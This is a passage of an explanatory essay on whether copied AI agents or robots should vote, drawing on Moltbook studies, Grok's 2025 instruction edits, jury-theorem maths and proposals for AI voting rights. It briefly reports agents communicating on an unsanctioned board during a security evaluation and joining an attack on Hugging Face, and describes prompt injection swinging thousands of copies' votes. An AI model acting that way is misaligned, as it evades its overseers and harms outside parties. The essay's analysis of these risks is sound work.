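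Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between their posts and their description also fell, from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. In a separate comparison of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their description after their most popular post than before it. Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities.

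There are simpler explanations. If agents drift from their descriptions anyway, their posts will match those descriptions less well after almost any event than before it. Also, 57% of the posts in the data belonged to a scheme for trading digital tokens and contained a line of computer code, and more than 356,000 of these appeared on a single day. An agent that joined the scheme would seem to abandon its persona suddenly. Li, Li and Zhou ran a stronger test of rewards by comparing the real scores with shuffled ones, and found no effect.

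The file that tells an agent how to behave is also separate from its public description, and it stays on the owner's machine, where researchers can't read it. Wilson and colleagues wrote these files themselves for their experiment, and the agents' style closely matched their instructions. An agent that doesn't match its public profile may therefore be following its private instructions exactly. To apply the test about assignment, an interviewer would need to see those instructions.

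### How much of Moltbook is political

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, provide the most direct evidence on politics. They used GPT-4o-mini to label 673,127 posts as political or not and as propaganda or not, and checked a sample of the labels against two experts' judgements. They defined propaganda as the deliberate use of persuasive techniques, such as slogans or appeals to fear, to promote an agenda.

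Only 2.5% of posts on the platform were political. Of these, 42% were political propaganda, which made up 1% of all posts. Of the 93,714 agents, 1,402 (1.5%) had posted propaganda. Ten agents produced 24% of it, and 50 agents, including those ten, produced 49%.

More than half of the political propaganda appeared in the platform's largest general community, where it made up less than 1% of posts. A few small communities contained little else, such as "26elections", where it made up 82% of posts. Other agents seldom responded with propaganda of their own. About 69% of the comments under propaganda posts were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, though this was higher than the 2.1% under ordinary posts.

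Reading Moltbook to work out the agents' politics would mostly mean reading a few very active accounts, some of which may have the same owner. The study did not record which side the propaganda took, and the other 98.5% may still have had political leanings they did not express. Models give political answers on questionnaires, but most agents on Moltbook seem to have had no instruction or other reason to bring up politics.

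### One edit to every copy of Grok

Agents from the same developer don't always act alike. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a security evaluation, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But changing the instructions that all copies share can shift them together, as happened at xAI several times in 2025.

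Like other chatbots, Grok starts each conversation with instructions from its developer, xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that these included one to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI founder Elon Musk spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, another founder, said that an employee had added it without approval.

The effect was more obvious on 14 May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa after users of the social network X asked it about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service, according to the Associated Press. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders could see some of the later edits.

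On 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted posts and removed the line, but when it apologised on 12 July, it blamed a different change, an update that had exposed the bot to outdated instructions for 16 hours. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions it identified included one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another about reflecting the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce extremist views that users had already expressed in the same thread.

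That second instruction amounted to telling every copy to mimic the ideology of the people it was talking to. Its effect depended on who those people were, so a copy in a friendly thread about gardening might have shown no sign of it. A single edit can therefore make copies more different from one another as well as more alike. If a manufacturer told all its robots to match the tone of their households, that one instruction would immediately make them seem to have many different personalities.

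For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times put 41 political survey questions to a version of Grok from May and several from July. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The company could easily change the answers every copy gave, but it had less control over which way they moved.

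On 10 July, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version of Grok named low birth rates instead.

Copies can also end up with the same opinion because they all look up the same person's views. After xAI released Grok 4 that month, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, but that because xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. Robots with the original habit would all agree with the head of their manufacturer on any subject he had discussed in public, and their opinions would change whenever his did.

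Grok's replies on X depended mainly on its instructions and the thread it was replying to, whereas each of the thousand robots would also have a year of its own notes. In the memory-swapping experiment, an agent's notes influenced its behaviour about as much as its persona did, so a robot's notes might limit the effect of a new instruction. A manufacturer could test this by giving the same political instruction to new robots and to robots with long memories, then comparing how much their answers changed.

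## How much a bloc of similar voters distorts a vote

If the thousand robots could vote on the tax, their similarity would cause two problems. Because they think alike, their thousand ballots would provide little more evidence about which policy is better than a handful would. And by voting together, they could decide far more elections than the same number of people voting separately.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

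In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. One option must be correct, and every voter must have the same chance, above one half, of choosing it. The voters must also be independent, meaning that learning one voter is right doesn't make it more likely that another is. Under these conditions, among groups with an odd number of voters, which can't tie, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

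Suppose 101 independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a tax would raise revenue. On average, about 61 will be right, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the voters are instead 101 perfect copies, they are either all right or all wrong, so their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

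Human voters aren't independent either. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but voters still share evidence, language and circumstances. If one voter is right, the shared evidence was probably good, which makes it more likely that the others are right too. Copied robots share all of this and also have the same weights.

Random sampling makes copies less alike, but a majority vote still repeats the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model leans towards the right answer on 60% of questions and the wrong one on the other 40%, and each copy has an 80% chance of voting the way the model leans. One copy is then right 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A majority of a thousand copies averages out the sampling and almost always follows the model's leaning, so it is right 60% of the time, and a million more copies would not improve on that. Dietrich and Spiekermann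 (2012) proved a general result of this kind, that under realistic conditions large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible.

### The effective number of voters

Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and perfect copying. To compare them, count each vote as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let σ² be the variance of a single vote and ρ the correlation between any two votes. The variance of the average of n votes is then

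[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first term in the numerator comes from the votes' separate variation and the second from the tendency of each pair to vary together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to groups of AI agents. For m independent voters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

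m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965, and survey statisticians have long used it for samples in which people from the same cluster give similar answers.

When ρ is 0, every voter counts in full, and when ρ is 1, the whole group counts as one voter. In between, the effective number of voters stays below 1/ρ, however large the group becomes. A million voters count as about 10 if their correlation is 0.1, and as about 100 if it is 0.01.

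The distortion depends heavily on whether the similarity extends across the whole fleet. If every pair among the thousand robots had a correlation of 0.6, they would count as 1.7 voters. Suppose instead that they formed a hundred groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each group and none between groups. The average correlation would then be only about 0.005, and the robots would count as about 156 voters.

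The political economist Krishna Ladha studied the problem in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991) and several later papers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) credits Ladha's 1992 article with extending Condorcet's theorem to correlated voters and showing that positive correlation reduces the effective number of independent votes. In a 1995 paper, Ladha was also among those who proved that more independence can improve majority decisions, because a correct vote is then more likely to offset another voter's mistake.

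Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer as the population grows if the average covariance between voters becomes small. A fleet of robots would meet this condition if it grew by adding more independent groups of ten, but not if it grew by adding copies with the same leaning.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. Ten independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, and who break ties with a coin, reach the right answer about 73% of the time. Suppose a million such voters are usually independent, but on one question in ten they all copy the same person. Their correlation is 0.1, so their effective number is also ten, yet their majority is right about 96% of the time. The majority's accuracy therefore depends on the pattern of correlation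 as well as its average. Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate up to a certain size, after which more members help.

### How many votes a panel of models is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 voters.

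The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number of voters, to 1.9. On this and two similar tests, simulated panels of ten people, with answers drawn from the same 100, counted as 4.0 to 5.8 voters. People's answers were therefore less alike than the models' but still far from independent.

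Copies of one model should count for even less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by having up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model answer questions alone and then revise their answers twice after seeing the others'. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the 30 copies produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents. The copies agreed almost completely before discussion began, so discussion was not the main cause.

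Mathematics problems with open-ended numerical answers allowed more varied answers. Thirty copies that only reconsidered their own answers counted as about six independent voters, while thirty that saw one another's answers counted as about 1.8. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing different models raised the limit. Whether the same figures would hold for political questions is unknown, because both studies used questions with a correct answer or one that most people preferred.

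### Penrose's square-root reasoning

A bloc can matter even when nobody is looking for a correct answer. In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out how voting power depends on the size of an electorate. Suppose everyone else decides by tossing a fair coin. Your vote changes the result only if the others split exactly in half, which has a probability of about √(2/(πN)) for N other voters. That is about one in 1,250 with a million other voters, and half that with four million.

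Penrose considered assemblies in which each country's delegation casts all its votes together. A citizen's chance of deciding the national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population, so he proposed giving each delegation a weight proportional to that square root. Weights proportional to population would give the citizens of large countries too much power.

The same square root explains why a small bloc can decide a vote. Each coin-toss vote adds one to the margin or subtracts one from it, so the margin among a million voters has a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes. A bloc of 2,000 copies decides the result whenever the others' margin is below 2,000 votes, which is two standard deviations. This happens about 95% of the time, although the bloc is only 0.2% of the electorate.

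If those 2,000 voters each tossed their own coin, most of their votes would cancel out, and they would reverse the result of the other million about 1.4% of the time. If one coin toss decided all 2,000 votes, they would reverse it about 48% of the time. Even if the copies split 80 to 20, their net margin of 1,200 votes would be larger than the margin among the other voters, and so decide the result, in about 77% of these elections.

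Real elections are rarely this close, because news, recessions and scandals move many voters in the same direction. Suppose that support for a proposal averages 50% but varies from one vote to the next with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The typical margin is then about 60,000 votes, and the bloc of 2,000 decides fewer than 3% of the elections. A correlation of just 0.0036 between human voters is enough to produce this change. This similarity makes human votes less informative, but it also makes a small bloc less likely to decide the result.

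Larger blocs would still be powerful in this second example. A bloc of 10,000 copies, the number 1X's Californian factory can build in its first year, would decide about 13% of the elections, and a bloc of 60,000 would decide about 68%.

Much of this power would belong to whoever controls what the copies have in common. The changes to Grok in 2025 show that a company can alter every copy's instructions in a day. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have, notes that all copies of a model generation have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also warns that a version of Claude could have mistaken views, and says people need to be able to correct these before they spread. These points are about Claude's conduct in general, but they apply to any fleet that votes.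 Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so it influences every copy.

### Ballots cast by language models

Several teams have compared language models' ballots with people's. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich voted on how to divide 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects. The team gave the same list of projects to 180 copies of GPT-4 Turbo and 180 copies of LLaMA-2, telling each that it was a university student in Zurich.

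When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, the students chose anywhere from two to all 24. The number GPT-4 chose varied much less, with a median of five. The researchers also had each voter choose exactly five projects and measured how much any two ballots differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no project in common. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4's ballots differed by 0.44 on average, so two copies typically shared three or four of their five choices. The students' ballots were more varied. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased GPT-4's average to 0.67, or two or three shared choices. Higher temperatures could make the models' votes as varied as the students', but also made them more random and less like the students' choices.

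Giving the models personas based on students' answers about favoured districts, types of project and the importance of cost made their ballots more realistic. Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling, perhaps because of a stereotype about students. With them, the correlation between its overall ranking of the projects and the students' ranking rose from 0.39 to 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. LLaMA-2's correlation rose from −0.04 to only 0.12. However, GPT-4 followed the stated interests too closely. Real students gave only about half their votes to their own district or favourite type of project, so they may also have been considering what other residents needed.

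The voting method affected the models more than the students. Yang and colleagues compared four methods: approving any number of projects, approving five, ranking five, and dividing ten points. The average agreement between the rankings these methods produced was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Reversing the order of the list also reshuffled LLaMA-2's collective ranking. In a fleet of copies, the ballot's layout could therefore also push thousands of votes the same way for reasons unrelated to politics.

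Both of those models are now old, and later work covers more models. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used six language models to test more than 50,000 voter personas, created from survey data, across 363 voting scenarios. In American national elections with two options, the models matched individual people's choices 84.5% of the time. In a vote with many options, on projects in the Swiss town of Aarau, the match was under 6%. A persona that predicts which party someone supports may therefore be a poor guide to that person's other choices. Removing the voters' stated project preferences from the personas reduced the match most, and removing their political interests reduced it least.

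The collective results in Aarau were much closer to the human ones, particularly under counting rules that try to represent voters proportionally. One of these, called equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and lets them fund only projects they voted for. The match averaged about 70% under the two proportional rules, well above the match when the most popular projects won until the money ran out. This is partly because equal shares funds more projects, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

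A better voting rule cannot add opinions that none of the voters hold. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated juries whose members had the outlook of the 16th, 20th or 21st century. When all the jurors came from the same century, all four voting rules chose the same answer in seven of nine cases. Another approach is to make the simulated voters differ before they vote. *CrowdLLM* (2025) found that model-generated votes tend to concentrate on a few options, and that giving each voter randomly generated beliefs spread the votes out more. Several projects still received very few votes until another component adjusted the choices to be more like people's.

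### Predicting people's votes

A robot might also vote on behalf of its owner, and would then need to predict what the owner would choose. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made during the 2022 presidential election between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on half of the participants, giving them each person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, then had them predict the choices of the other half.

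The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do. But they were more accurate for left-wing and university-educated participants, so they would have represented some groups worse than others. Taking the majority prediction of several models was no more accurate than using single models, as one would expect if the models made many of the same mistakes.

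The predictions also helped estimate what the whole group wanted. A random 5% of the participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were, while the same sample with the models' predictions added accounted for about 75%. This is a good result for a survey, but it does not show that the models would vote correctly on each person's behalf. A model would predict the same choices for any two people with the same age, sex, education, location and politics. A system that voted using these predictions could therefore create blocs among people who disagree.

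Someone might also try to manipulate such a system through *prompt injection*, which means writing text that steers any model that reads it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this kind of attack. If 2,000 copies of a model read the same document before voting, one successful attack could change most of their votes, whereas bribing or deceiving 2,000 people takes effort for each person.

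### Why the formulas cannot decide who deserves a vote

The problem with giving a thousand copies only as many votes as their effective number is that the same calculation would take votes away from people. In the Brazilian data, the party-line rule was right 71% of the time when it predicted left-wing participants' choices of Lula's policies. Suppose that all of a party's supporters follow its line on 71% of questions and depart from it independently on the rest. If the line is yes as often as no, the correlation between two supporters is (0.71 − 0.29)², or about 0.18. A party with ten million supporters would then count as fewer than six voters.

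Discounting votes for similarity would also reduce the voting power of identical twins. Their answers to a typical political question correlate at 0.47, so a pair would count as about 1.4 voters, but no democracy gives twins fewer than two votes.

The effective number measures only how much information a group's votes carry, which matters if the purpose of voting is to find a correct answer. Even then, some versions of the jury theorem exclude partisans. For example, *Voting in Search of the Public Good* assumes that people vote according to their own best judgement and not with a bloc or faction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes procedural reasons for giving people a vote, such as a right to an equal opportunity to influence decisions. This right does not depend on whether somebody's opinion is unusual.

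Votes also protect interests. If a thousand people depend on the same hospital, they will probably all vote to keep it open. Their agreement is no reason to count them as one person, because each of them would suffer if it closed. The same would be true of a thousand robots if each had something of its own to lose. If none of them did, making their opinions more independent would not give them a claim to vote.

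There are still good reasons to treat a fleet differently from a party, based on how the bloc forms and who controls it. A party has to persuade its supporters one at a time, and any of them can change their mind or stay at home. If each robot had a vote, a manufacturer or a wealthy buyer could add 5,000 votes to one side in two weeks, at PrimeBOT's rate of production, without persuading anybody. A party and a fleet could have the same correlation, so a remedy based only on the effective number, such as fractional votes, would not account for this difference.

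## Proposals for AI voting and political representation

An AI program with the right to vote could gain extra votes by copying itself. In Cato Unbound's *Don't Let the Robots Distract You*, the economist David Friedman imagines a program that is a citizen of a democracy. Just before election day, it rents ten thousand computers for two days each and loads a copy of itself onto every one. Friedman asks whether it now has ten thousand votes, and whether having all but one of the computers shut down afterward would be mass suicide or mass murder. Most proposals for AI voting try to prevent this kind of abuse without wronging copies that may be separate persons.

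### Mass-produced voters

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. Human parents also create new voters, but they have to wait about 18 years and can't be sure how the child will vote. A robot manufacturer could create voters without that delay, and could question one robot beforehand to see which way the rest would lean.

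In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason. If these machines became an enormous majority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to control welfare payments and the system of property rights. If each also had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive.

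Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging a restriction on digital minds by whether we would accept it for humans in the same position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves exactly, countries would probably amend their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most copies. Similar rules may therefore be acceptable for digital minds.

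Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. This principle would rule out a law that denied robots the vote merely because they are machines, but it could allow one that restricted voting for anyone able to produce a thousand adult copies of themselves in an afternoon.

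However, the test fits Friedman's program better than it fits factory-made robots. A person who duplicates herself chooses to do so and can accept the consequences in advance, but a robot has no say in whether its manufacturer copies it.

### No votes for AI systems

The simplest remedy is to give AI systems no votes. This would stop Friedman's program and any fleet of robots, whatever their opinions. The electorate would lose very little information by excluding a thousand robots that still shared one opinion, but the rule would also exclude a thousand robots that had become separate persons, each with something to lose.

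In *Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) expects AI development to produce systems that might be persons or might fall far short of personhood. If we treat them as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for entities that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we don't, we may grievously wrong them. In *New in Draft*, he adds that a duplicate who cannot vote is not fully equal to her original.

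*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

The best reply is that wrongly excluding robots is much easier to correct than wrongly admitting a mass-produced majority. A parliament can admit robots later, although it cannot undo the wrong they have already suffered. If it admits the majority first, it may never be able to reverse its decision, because the new voters could block any change. This is a good reason to exclude AI systems for now, but not permanently. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing many human groups.

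AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that banning only AI voting would be better than banning every kind of legal status for AI. It also mentions that letting AI systems take part in democracy by voting might align them with human norms of civic duty. There is no evidence for this yet, and a robot with fixed weights would learn little from voting beyond what it wrote in its notes.

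### Limits on copying

A government could instead give robots votes but limit how many copies anybody may make. Schwitzgebel considers a rule that each AI person may duplicate itself only once a year. Under this rule, Friedman's program could have cast only two votes, but the robot population could still double every year. A thousand robots would become about a million in ten years and more than 65 million in 16.

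Schwitzgebel therefore also considers making AI reproduction as slow and costly as human reproduction, so that AI persons would fit into existing institutions. He concedes that AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive.

If the copies did not diverge, the limit would have to keep their bloc small compared with the usual margin of victory. In the earlier example with realistic swings in opinion, a bloc of 2,000 among a million voters seldom changed the result, but one of 60,000 decided most elections. If the copies did diverge, the same limit would prevent the creation of distinct individuals who posed no such danger.

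Manufacturers also have good nonpolitical reasons to make robots. A quota low enough to protect elections could close a factory that produces 10,000 robots a year. The government could apply the quota only to robots with votes, but then most robots could not vote, and the objections to excluding them would apply again.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because people could copy a robot's weights in private. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need the power to monitor privately owned computers that could run such minds. They also suggest that copies produced by illegal mass replication might be given less political power than similar minds created legally. That would remove much of the incentive to make them, but it would penalise the copies for somebody else's offence.

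### Sharing one vote among the copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If Friedman's program made 10,000 copies, the original and each copy would have 1/10,001 of a vote. The program would gain no voting power by copying itself, so nobody would have to limit the number of copies.

Splitting one vote among copies works well if they never diverge, because their shared opinion counts as one vote however many machines hold it. It would be a poor fit for Shriya, Schwitzgebel's robot person who duplicates herself. The scientist and the parent at home would each have half a vote for life, even after their values and personalities had grown apart. If each duplicated herself again, all four would have a quarter of a vote.

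Splitting one vote equally among a robot's copies would also create new ways to cheat. A political opponent who stole a robot's file and ran 999 unauthorised copies would leave the original with a thousandth of a vote. Officials would have to decide what happens to a copy's share when it shuts down. If the share passed to the other copies, each copy would gain voting power when others were destroyed. If the share disappeared, the group would lose part of its vote with every breakdown.

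Factory-made robots raise a more basic problem for the rule, because they aren't copies of anyone who has a vote. The company that makes them has no vote to share, and few buyers would give up half their vote to own a robot. The rule therefore suits citizens who copy themselves, but does little to settle what voting rights factory-made robots should have.

One improvement would be to give each copy a fraction of a vote at first and increase it as the copy built a separate life. Somebody would then have to decide how much time or change was enough for a full vote.

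### Waiting periods and proof of divergence

Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI person who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. A waiting period would stop this. He thinks 18 years would be excessive for minds that are mature from the start, so he considers seven years, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship.

A seven-year wait would make cheating far more expensive, because Friedman's program would have to rent its computers for seven years instead of two days. But a patient owner could still do it, and Schwitzgebel expects that such a wait could produce political chaos after a few election cycles. He also points out that somebody could save money by running AI duplicates slowly. Unless the law counted experience rather than calendar time, a copy could be switched off for most of the seven years.

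Waiting also doesn't solve the problem of the census. If a million duplicates appeared the day before the count, their region could gain seats in parliament. The humans who lived there would have more power, even though the duplicates could not vote.

The copies would enter the electorate as separate voters, as intended, only if they diverged during the wait; otherwise, the wait would just delay their entry as one enormous bloc. To prevent this, a law could require each copy to prove that it had diverged.

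An examiner could test each robot repeatedly, as biologists did with the clonal fish, but a manufacturer could easily produce the required differences by giving each robot its own personality and views on minor subjects while making them all agree on robot taxes. A robot's notes would also be weak evidence of a separate life, because the manufacturer could write them.

The requirement could also penalise robots for reasoning well. Two copies that read different reports, discussed them honestly and reached the same conclusion would look less divergent than two that ignored each other. No country makes young adults prove they disagree with their parents before they can vote. Under Shulman and Bostrom's test, a waiting period is much easier to defend than an examination of opinions, because immigrants already have to wait to vote.

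### Less weight for similar voters

Another approach would let every copy vote but weight their ballots by the effective number of voters. Perfect copies would share one vote, and their combined vote would grow as they diverged. Unlike a waiting period, this weighting would adjust automatically.

The rule would have to apply only to copies, or it would also take votes from twins and loyal party supporters. Singling out copies would need some justification other than similarity, such as the fact that nobody can manufacture twins or party supporters on demand.

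Even then, the copies could manipulate the measure. Suppose officials calculate the correlation from a thousand robots' votes on 50 questions. The robots toss separate coins on the 49 questions they don't care about and vote as a bloc on the one they do. Their average correlation would be only about 0.02, so they would count as about 48 voters instead of one. If the officials looked only at the question the robots cared about, they could not distinguish a coordinated bloc from a thousand independent voters who all found the same argument convincing.

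The calculation also needs a record of how the robots vote. Officials could count the fleet's ballots separately, without recording which robot cast each one, but a unanimous result would still reveal every robot's choice.

### One representative for a whole model line

Since copies may have closely related beliefs and desires, a country could give political representation to a whole line of copies rather than to each member. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances may share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. They compare this with holding people responsible for what they did when they were younger, and note that two instances could be more alike than one person is at two distant times.

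A single vote for a line of identical robots would reflect their opinion accurately. But suppose a line of a thousand had diverged, with the 600 in clinics favouring a bill and the 400 on farms opposing it. If the line cast its one vote by majority, the farm robots would have no influence on the result. The line could split the vote 60 to 40, but each robot would still have only a thousandth of a vote.

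A compromise would apply Penrose's rule for national delegations and give each line a weight equal to the square root of its size. A thousand robots would then have about 32 votes, and a million would have 1,000. However, Penrose's calculation assumes that the members of each delegation decide independently. If a million robots are certain to agree, there is no reason to give them more weight than a single robot.

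It is also unclear where one line ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (2026) tells a story about an incident involving agents that run on Claude and Qwen models, and discusses how many AI actors took part. Each agent might count separately because it has its own tasks and memory, or agents from different companies might act together so closely that they count as one. A developer with a vote for each line would have an incentive to divide its products, for example by releasing a slightly retrained model every week and claiming 52 lines a year.

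*How to Count AIs* also describes a "thin" form of identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human principal, the person it acts for. A country could similarly group robots by the person or company that controls them. That would stop a developer from gaining votes by splitting its models, but each group's representative would speak for the company as much as for the robots.

### Seats and consultation without votes

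Robots could also advise a parliament without voting in it. A clinic robot might know that patients miss appointments because a bus route has closed, and a legislator could use that information without giving the robot any power. If the copies had not diverged, officials would only need to question one of them in several wordings and collect the others' notes. If they had diverged, officials would need to hear from robots in different places, because a clinic robot could not represent what a farm robot had learned.

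Rost describes a British precedent for one kind of consultation, a standing committee created to advise Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. A similar committee on AI would advise on whether robots have experiences and interests at all, not on what their opinions are. The first question matters more to their claim to a vote.

If robots have interests, consultation is weak protection, because a government can ignore what it hears. A law could require ministers to publish a reply to each recommendation, but it could not make them agree. A seat without a vote could also become another channel for lobbying, since a company could write the instructions of the robot that held it. The robot's testimony would be more useful if the company had to publish those instructions and let outsiders question other copies of the robot.

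Despite these weaknesses, consultation is probably the safest remedy to try first. A parliament can expand it, repeat it with other models or end it, and a mistake would not give anyone permanent control over elections.

### Whether the right to vote depends on disagreement

Identical twins and loyal partisans each keep a full vote however closely they agree, but several of these remedies would require robots to diverge from one another to earn a vote. A vote also protects its holder's interests, which can be at stake even when nobody disagrees.

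If a thousand identical robots each wanted to go on existing, a law allowing their owners to scrap them would threaten all of them.

Having interests is not enough to justify a right to vote, however. Children have interests in schools, health care and the climate, but countries deny them the vote because they doubt children's judgement. Robots may have enough judgement to compare two tax policies but nothing to gain or lose from either. A convincing claim to vote would require both interests and judgement, neither of which depends on having unusual opinions.

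If the clinic robot and the farm robot held different views, and both views passed the tests of a genuine opinion, it would be more plausible that the robots were two separate holders of opinions. It wouldn't be proof, because a single model can play two characters.

Designers could also choose a robot's interests, a problem that does not arise with human voters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could create minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for somebody to press a particular red button at least once. A company could just as easily make a thousand robots that wanted the company to receive a subsidy. If everyone with an interest in a decision deserved a vote on it, the company could create a thousand votes for its own subsidy.

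### Who controls the copies' votes

A manufacturer's control over how robots vote is a more serious objection to robot voting than the robots' similarity. A manufacturer could make a fleet look independent by designing 600 robots to support a bill and 400 to oppose it. The robots would disagree about as much as a human electorate, but the manufacturer would still have chosen the result.

Parents and teachers also influence how people vote. Friedman, however, points out that children have some control over what they come to believe. A program cannot reject rules that a programmer wrote into it before it ran. Modern developers mostly train their models instead of writing such rules, and the results can surprise them, as the changes to Grok showed. Their control is therefore imperfect, but still far greater than a parent's.

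Shulman and Bostrom defend some engineering of preferences. A human child would develop inclinations without anyone designing them, but an AI may have no natural default, so its makers have to choose its preferences. Engineered desires might also conflict with a human's deeper ones, whereas designers might be able to make a digital mind more unified. These are good reasons to think that the engineering need not wrong the robot, but they do not show that it is fair to the other voters, who would be competing with whoever chose the robot's preferences.

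Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers might protect people, when machines outnumber them, by creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. These minds would design later generations to want the same. But this gives enormous power to whoever designs the first generation, and a dictator could use the same method.

The usual protection against pressure on voters is the secret ballot, which prevents an employer or landlord from checking how somebody voted. It would do little to protect a robot, because the manufacturer could load the robot's weights and notes into a test machine, show it the ballot a hundred times and learn how the robot was likely to vote. If the manufacturer disliked the result, it could change the robot's instructions before election day.

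An electoral authority could reduce this danger by recording the robots' weights and instructions and forbidding changes for some months before a vote. It could also give each robot the right to refuse political instructions from its owner. These measures would prevent last-minute edits such as those to Grok, but they could not remove a leaning the developer had trained into the weights years earlier.

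If the copies diverged through their own experience, the developer's influence would gradually weaken. A robot that refused a political instruction from its developer, and could explain why, would have a stronger claim to a vote than one that only held different opinions from the other copies.

### An AI delegate for every citizen

A separate proposal lets AI systems vote on people's behalf without giving the systems political rights of their own. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, argues that direct democracy is impractical because citizens cannot study every bill. In her model, each citizen has an AI agent that reflects that person's opinions, moral intuitions and priorities for public spending. The agents read and vote on each proposal. Citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and can step in on any question.

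This avoids Friedman's problem, because the number of votes depends on the number of people. Copying a delegate a thousand times would gain its owner no extra votes. A model's tendency to adopt its user's politics weakens a robot's claim to an opinion of its own, but it is less of a problem in a delegate, which is supposed to represent its owner's views.

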